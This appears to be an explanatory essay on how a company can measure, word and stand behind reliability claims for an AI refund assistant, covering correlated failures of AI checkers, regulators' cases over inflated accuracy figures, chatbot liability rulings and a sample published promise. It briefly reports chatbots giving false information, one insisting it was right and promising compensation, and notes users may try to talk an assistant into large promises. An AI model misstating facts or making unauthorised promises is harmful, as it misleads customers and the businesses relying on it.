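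Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used a standard formula to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

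With three or more layers, the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine how often all the layers fail together. Imagine three checkers that each miss half of all errors, where any two of them both miss a quarter. Each pair looks independent, but all three may miss an eighth of the errors, a quarter, or none, depending on how the pairs overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern. The airline should still count how often all its layers fail together instead of calculating it from pairs.

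Some recent evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models check AI agents' work against written criteria. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, was unusually strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Low overlap doesn't establish independence, though. If two independent checkers each err on 10% of cases, both will be wrong on only about 5% of the cases that at least one gets wrong.

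### Mobileye's True Redundancy

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made a safety argument that relies on components failing separately. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, set it out in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* (2020). He estimates that human drivers in the US have an accident with injuries about once in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that were ten times as safe and each drove five hours a day would still have an accident every day. Shashua therefore wants a system 1,000 times as safe as human drivers, with one accident in 50 million hours, and notes that collecting enough driving data to validate that figure would be unwieldy.

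Mobileye's solution is to build two complete perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Most competitors merge the data from all their sensors into one picture of the road. Shashua compares the two systems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, and says the probability that both crash at once is, "by all likelihood", the product of their individual crash probabilities. According to Mobileye's product page *True Redundancy*, validation requires tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions.

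If two systems fail independently, and each makes an error serious enough to cause an accident once in 7,100 hours, both will do so in the same hour about once in 50 million hours. For each system, a test of about 21,000 hours without a failure would support that individual rate.

But if the two systems' failures have a correlation of just 0.01, both fail in the same hour about once in 700,000 hours, which is 14 times as good as a human driver instead of 1,000 times. If nothing is known about the dependence, the Fréchet bound guarantees only that both fail together no more often than a single system fails, which is once in 7,100 hours and worse than a human driver.

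In its investor slides, Mobileye describes a related design in which one system finds the lane, another checks the result, and a third takes over if the check fails. Mobileye says the combined error is proportional to the square of the individual error rate if the systems fail independently. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company for laying out its assumptions but found it "hard to believe" that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as Mobileye assumed.

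Different kinds of sensors have different weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera and leave radar unaffected. But both systems drive through the same snowstorm, and the same company decides which objects each should learn to recognise. Mobileye would have to measure how much these common causes matter, which would eliminate the saving in test hours. Demonstrating a joint failure rate of one in 50 million hours directly would take about 150 million hours without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such high levels of reliability. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates therefore can't guarantee their joint failure rate. Two separate systems are still a sensible design, partly because one can keep the car going if the other breaks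 down.

### What makes joint failures rarer

A fixed rule is the best second layer for any requirement it can express. If the $50 rule checks every order, its failure rate for unapproved orders above $50 is zero. The joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller of the two layers' rates, so it is also zero.

For requirements that code can't enforce, a checker helps more if it uses different information from the language model. If the language model and the checker both read a customer's letter, an ambiguous sentence can mislead both. A checker that takes the length of the delay from the airline's flight records won't repeat a mistake caused by the letter.

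The question given to the checker also matters. Jin and colleagues had their models answer the medical questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, and 79% of the time the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer. In their own method, the model answers a narrower question. It first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. Then, in a fresh session where it sees neither answer, it reports what the image shows, and this report determines whether the original approval stands. The method reduced wrong approvals by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer. The airline could similarly ask its checker whether the letter says that the customer travelled, instead of whether the refund is correct.

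Asking the same kind of model several times helps less, because the attempts tend to share misreadings. For example, ten wrong approvals passed all three of Amazon's translations.

### Measuring the checker on the errors it will meet

An end-to-end test counts the failures of the complete system, so it doesn't require any assumption about whether the components fail independently. The airline should base its promise on that test whenever it can run enough cases. It also needs the checker's own miss rate to know which part to improve.

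It can get this rate from answers that employees read anyway. Suppose the checker blocks 300 answers a day, and employees who review them find that 80 were wrong. The sample of released answers suggests that about 20 wrong ones got through. That makes about 100 errors in total, of which the checker missed about 20%. This estimate is rough, since with the test's upper bound of 39 released errors, the miss rate would be about a third.

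Wrong answers that somebody writes for the test are a poor substitute for the language model's own errors, which usually look plausible. An engineer who changes "$180" to "$1,800", for example, creates an error that is easy to spot. Errors from another language model are also unsuitable, because the checker may detect them more easily.

Gorbett and colleagues' method detects some shared errors without labels. The airline gives the language model and the checker two opposite statements, such as "this customer is owed a refund" and "this customer is not owed a refund", each in a separate request. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The share of statement pairs where this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. The method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. In three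 of the researchers' datasets, it revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, after an adjustment for their tendency to say yes.

The airline can keep the wrong answers that employees find and use them to compare new checkers until it replaces the language model, provided nobody tunes a checker on those answers.

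## Wording the promise and standing behind it

A failure rate in an advertisement is a claim of fact, so a company in the United States must have evidence for it before publishing it. Regulators have acted against two companies over figures much like those the airline or its vendor might want to use.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a system that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. By September 2024 the system had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same limit. If the rate is per summary, it would allow up to 54 severe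 errors in 5.4 million summaries.

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, investigated Pieces and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. In the press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), Paxton's office wrote that it had found deceptive claims, and then, more cautiously, that the figures "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". The office did not publish its own rate.

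Under the agreement, Pieces has to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and tell hospitals how to use the products and how the products could cause harm. The company paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one year.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) summarises the company's reply, which objected that the agreement doesn't mention safety and deals only with how Pieces reports hallucination rates. The company said it reports them using a severity scale that took several years to develop, and that no such scale exists for the whole industry.

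That is a fair reason for a company to build its own scale, but a hospital can't check the rate without knowing which errors the company counts as severe. If a wrong drug dose is "severe" only when a nurse would probably act on it, the rate will be much lower than if every wrong dose counts. The company should therefore give its definition alongside the rate. It should also explain how it counted, because supporting a rate this low takes about 300,000 checked cases without a failure. Pieces had produced 18 times that many summaries, but a qualified person would have had to compare each one in the test with the patient's record.

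### Workado and "98 percent"

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that classifies text as written by a person or by an AI system, and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported.

According to the complaint, Workado had not built or trained the model in its detector. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports that the company took the model from Hugging Face, a public collection of AI models. The model's developers had trained it only on academic writing and only to recognise text from ChatGPT, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text, and the advertisement also named other AI systems. The model was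 right 53.2% of the time on non-academic AI-written text.

In its announcement, the FTC described this as an accuracy of 53 percent on general-purpose content and quoted an official saying the product "did no better than a coin toss". But CyberScoop and the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) both describe the 53% as the share of AI-written texts that the model recognised. This is the model's recall, which doesn't measure how often it wrongly flagged human texts. If it flagged 5% of them, its accuracy on an equal mix of human and AI-written texts would be about 74%, well above a coin toss. Even if it never flagged a human text, its accuracy on that mix would be 76.6%, still too low to support the advertisement.

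The Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing, but each later violation of the order can cost it up to $53,088. The company also had to email its customers that it had stopped making the claim.

The order's definition of evidence is useful to anyone who has to support an accuracy figure. Workado may make a claim about how well its detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must have it each time it makes the claim. CyberScoop takes this to mean that Workado must repeat its tests for every new claim. The wording seems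 a little less strict, since a recent test of an unchanged product could still be timely. A test from before the release of a popular new language model probably wouldn't be.

The company must also keep the records behind a claim. The text that the Commission proposed in April 2025, FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), lists them in detail:

- the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the choice of method
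- the test data, where they came from, and how many cases of each kind they contain
- the steps that kept training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results
- any tests or complaints that cast doubt on the claim

Most of these records address a way that a measured rate can mislead, such as testing on the wrong population or picking the best of several results. An airline would learn more from asking a vendor for the same six items than from the vendor's accuracy figure.

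### The FTC's approach in 2026

The Commission has become more lenient towards some AI companies since 2025, but not towards those that overstate their products' accuracy. Under the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Commission was to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce large numbers of reviews whether or not they were accurate.

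Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained the decision in a speech, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). He argued that it is wrong to condemn a service merely because somebody could misuse it. He also defended the Workado case as good for the AI industry, because deception discourages people from adopting a new technology.

In May 2026 three marketing companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over an "Active Listening" tool that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that no such tool existed and that the companies were reselling email lists. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the FTC's thirteenth case since 2024 about exaggerated AI claims. Seven of the last eight concerned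 claims made to other businesses, so a vendor can't assume that the rules protect only consumers.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards the companies' own goals. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology do not break the law by themselves, but a company that overstates how rare they are may be deceiving its customers. If the Commission keeps this distinction, the airline's 20 wrong answers a day would not be a violation, but advertising "zero hallucinations" might be.

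These positions are not settled law. In March 2026, the think tank TechFreedom argued against issuing any policy statement, writing that no court or FTC judge appeared to have decided any of the Commission's AI consumer cases on the merits (*Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments*, 2026). The companies settled, so no judge has ruled on how large a test has to be. Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing.

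### Declared accuracy in the EU

By contrast, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to declare each system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This legal category includes AI for hiring people and judging their creditworthiness. The systems must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that can affect the accuracy.

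These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Airline refunds are not on the list, so the airline's assistant will probably never have to comply.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not prescribe a measure, so a provider could choose one that makes its system look good. For example, the provider of a checker like Amazon's could declare its 99.4% "soundness" and leave out its 14.9% recall.

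### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement

A company can also owe an individual customer money because of a false answer. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved passengers within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. It argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in February 2024, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another.

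A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article by Cai, gives the court's reasons. An AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company that provided it. The company would be liable only if it was at fault, and it was not, because it had warned users about errors and taken measures against them. The student had also shown no actual harm.

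The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT's answer to a journalist included the false claim that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could make errors.

These rulings come from three legal systems, and none binds the others. The airline's refund assistant is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot than to the general chatbots the student and the journalist were using. Moffatt asked a company about its own prices, on its own website, and lost money by relying on the answer, while neither the student nor the journalist seems to have lost anything by believing what they were told. Being right 99.8% of the time would not have helped Air Canada against Moffatt. The airline should therefore expect to pay when a customer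 reasonably relies on a wrong answer, whatever failure rate it has published.

### A promise to pay

Many guarantees are promises to pay if something goes wrong, and they can be valuable without showing how often that will happen. Suppose a vendor offers the airline's customers $100 for every proven error. The assistant makes about 600 errors a month, but if only 5% of the affected customers notice and claim, the vendor pays $3,000 and can add that to the price. A vendor with a much worse product could make the same offer and charge more. Large payments give a vendor a reason to reduce errors, but a buyer still needs a test to measure how many there are.

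A service credit is a discount given on the next bill when a service misses a target. Suppose the airline pays a vendor $20,000 a month, with a 10% credit if the error rate exceeds 1%. If the rate rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, the assistant gives about 3,000 more wrong answers a month. If each one costs the airline $40, it loses $120,000 and gets back $2,000. Contracts often make the credit the only remedy, so the airline should ask for a right to leave and for compensation related to its losses.

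A warranty is a promise in a contract that a product has certain properties. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that nearly all US states use for sales of goods, a seller's specific factual claim can become a warranty, and a general statement that there are "no warranties" doesn't cancel it. This rule may not help the airline much, because courts often treat hosted software as a service rather than goods. Contracts between businesses also usually include a clause stating that the written contract is the entire agreement, which can exclude promises made in the brochure. The simplest protection is to copy the figure from the brochure into the contract, with its definition and its test, and a vendor's refusal to do so is a reason to doubt the figure.

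Regulators tolerate small print less than contract law does. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Corpay, which sells fuel cards, had broken the law, partly because it did not make clear enough that an advertised discount was not guaranteed (Mufarrige cites the case). In December 2025 Instacart, a grocery delivery company, settled allegations that included a false "100% satisfaction guarantee". The FTC's July 2026 proposal also says that a company must disclose hidden steering more prominently the further the steering departs from what customers expect (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). That rule is about steering, but a headline promising "zero hallucinations" probably needs a correction at least as prominent. A line in the terms of service reading "outputs may be inaccurate" contradicts the headline without correcting the impression it gave.

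Insurance can cover part of the loss, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for its professional liability policies, covering any claim that arises from the use of AI. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so they would seldom cover a wrong refund, and the airline's vendor should look for exclusions in its professional liability policy instead.

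Specialist policies cover some of the gap. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurance covers deterioration, so a single mistake is not enough for a payment. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% when the insurer first assessed it to 85% later. The airline would still pay for the errors its assistant was already making when it was assessed. Such a policy also requires an initial performance test, which the airline needs for its promise anyway.

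### Changes that make the evidence out of date

The airline's evidence covers one configuration, one group of customers and one refund policy. The changes that affect the $50 rule differ from those that affect the measured error rate.

| Change | The $50 rule | The measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Still holds | Needs a new sample |
| Edited prompt | Still holds | Needs a new sample |
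| New learned checker, or a new threshold for it | Still holds | Needs a new sample |
| New text in the refund policy | Still holds, unless the limit changes | Needs a new sample, graded by the new policy |
| New kinds of customers or claims | Still holds | Remains true of last month's requests only |
| New route to the payment service | Needs a new search for bypasses | Unaffected, if the answers stay the same |
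| New format for refund orders | Needs a new check that the amounts match | Unaffected, if the answers stay the same |

The airline can release a small change or an obvious improvement without a retest, as engineers sometimes want, but it can't attach last month's figure to it. A better model will probably lower the error rate, but it may also make different errors, and the checker may be worse at detecting them.

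The airline may not know when a vendor replaces the model behind a hosted service, or when customers begin to write about a new kind of ticket. The contract should require the vendor to keep a named version available and to announce changes in advance. To catch unannounced changes, the airline can send the same few hundred old requests to the assistant every night and compare only the refund amounts, since the wording varies between runs anyway.

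Figures that need no human grading can also give early warnings. The checker normally blocks about 300 of the 10,000 answers a day, and this number varies by about 17 from chance alone. A day with 400 blocked answers almost certainly means something has changed, though not necessarily the error rate. Complaints are a weaker signal, because customers who receive too little money may complain, but few will report receiving too much.

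The airline can tell whether the error rate has changed only by grading answers. Checking 3,000 randomly drawn answers every month, at two minutes each, takes employees 100 hours. The airline also has to decide in advance how many errors should trigger an alarm. With a true rate of 0.2%, a sample contains 6 errors on average, but it will often contain 8 or 9 by chance.

| True error rate | Average number of errors in 3,000 | Chance of 11 or more |
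|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (unchanged) | 6 | 4% |
| 0.4% | 12 | 65% |
| 0.6% | 18 | 97% |

If the alarm is set at 11 errors, an unchanged assistant would trigger it about once in two years. A tripled error rate would almost always trigger it within a month, but a doubled rate would go undetected about one month in three.

This also affects which error rate the airline should promise. Its October test found 6 errors in 3,000, which supports a rate below 0.4%. If it promised to prove a rate below 0.4% every month, it could have no more than 6 errors in each test, and an unchanged assistant would fail 39% of the time. A limit of 0.6% allows up to 10 errors, which an unchanged assistant will pass in 96% of months. So the airline can report 0.4% as last month's result and accept 0.6% as the limit at which it has to act.

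### The refund assistant's promise

The airline could publish the following statement. The dates and results are invented, like the airline.

> **Refund assistant: what we promise**
>
> 1. *Approval.* The assistant cannot send a refund order above $50 to our payment service unless an employee has approved that order. This applies to every request, whatever you or the assistant write. It depends on three conditions: the payment service accepts the assistant's orders only through the program that checks the limit, the program checks the full amount the bank will pay, and nobody can change an order after approval. We last tested these conditions on 2 November 2026.
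>
> 2. *Errors.* Our employees checked 3,000 answers drawn at random from all those the assistant sent to customers in October 2026. We counted an answer as wrong if it gave a refund amount, condition or deadline that differed from what our policy gave that customer on that day, or if it left out a condition that decided the outcome. Six answers were wrong (0.2%). We are 95% confident that the error rate for answers of this kind was below 0.4%. The assistant passed 3% of requests to an employee without answering them.
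>
> 3. *What we do not promise.* Any answer may be wrong. The error rate is an average and may be higher for some languages or unusual tickets. It does not apply to people who try to mislead the assistant. The $50 limit applies to each order, so several smaller refunds on one ticket can exceed $50 in total without approval. An employee may also approve a refund by mistake.
>
> 4. *Retesting.* We check 3,000 new answers every month and publish the result here. If we change the language model, its instructions, the checker or the refund policy, the figures in point 2 no longer apply, and we will say so here until we have new ones. If 11 or more of the 3,000 answers are wrong, we will return to the last version that passed or switch the assistant off until we have corrected the problem and a new sample has passed.
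>
> 5. *If we get it wrong.* If you ask for a review, an employee will reply within five working days. If we owed you more than the assistant told you, we will pay the difference. If it told you that we owed you more than our policy allows, and you gave us true information and relied on the answer, we will pay what it told you.

The airline should not combine points 1 and 2 into one sentence about "safe and accurate refunds". Point 1 covers every request, while point 2 is about an average, so a reader of the combined sentence would assume the answers are as certain as the $50 rule. The error rate is in the past tense because the test measured October's answers.

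The promise about payment in point 5 follows from the Air Canada case. It costs the airline little if errors are as rare as the test suggests, and it protects the customers who do get a wrong answer, which a low error rate can't do. The airline's lawyers may want to cap the amount, because someone will try to talk the assistant into promising a large sum. Requiring that the customer relied on the answer offers some protection against this. A cap would also be fair if it appeared in the same paragraph as the promise, but putting it in the terms of service would repeat the mistake of letting the small print contradict the headline.

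The marketing department will probably resist point 3 the most. An airline that doesn't want to admit the gap about smaller refunds can close it by having the rule check the total already refunded on the ticket.

### The same product, badly described

A less careful airline could describe the same assistant like this:

> "Our 99.9% accurate AI refund assistant never hallucinates. Two independent layers of deterministic protection verify every answer, and no customer ever receives more than $50 without human approval. Your satisfaction is guaranteed.*
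>
> *AI outputs may be inaccurate. The service comes without warranties of any kind."

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "99.9% accurate" | It doesn't define an error or give a date or population. The test found 99.8% of answers right and supports a claim of only 99.6%. |
| "never hallucinates" | It leaves the word undefined, and most readers will take it to exclude the six wrong answers that employees found. |
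| "Two independent layers" | Nobody has shown that the layers fail independently. The checker misses about a fifth of the language model's errors. |
| "deterministic protection" | Only the $50 rule is a fixed rule. The checker is a learned model. |
| "verify every answer" | The checker approves or blocks every answer, but its approval doesn't prove that an answer is right. |
| "no customer ever receives more than $50" | The rule covers single orders, so two $40 refunds would break this promise. |
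| "Your satisfaction is guaranteed" | It names no payment, deadline or procedure, and has no bearing on how often the assistant is wrong. |
| "may be inaccurate ... without warranties" | The small print takes back the first sentence. |
| No version or retest date | The text can stay on the website unchanged after the airline replaces the model. |

Several of these phrases are based on a true statement, as "linked hallucination-free legal citations" was at LexisNexis. An advertisement can also be shorter than the full promise. The airline could write, "An employee approves every refund order above $50. In October we checked 3,000 of our assistant's answers and found 6 wrong. If it gives you a wrong answer, we'll put it right." This would fit on a banner with a link to the five points, and the airline has evidence for each sentence.
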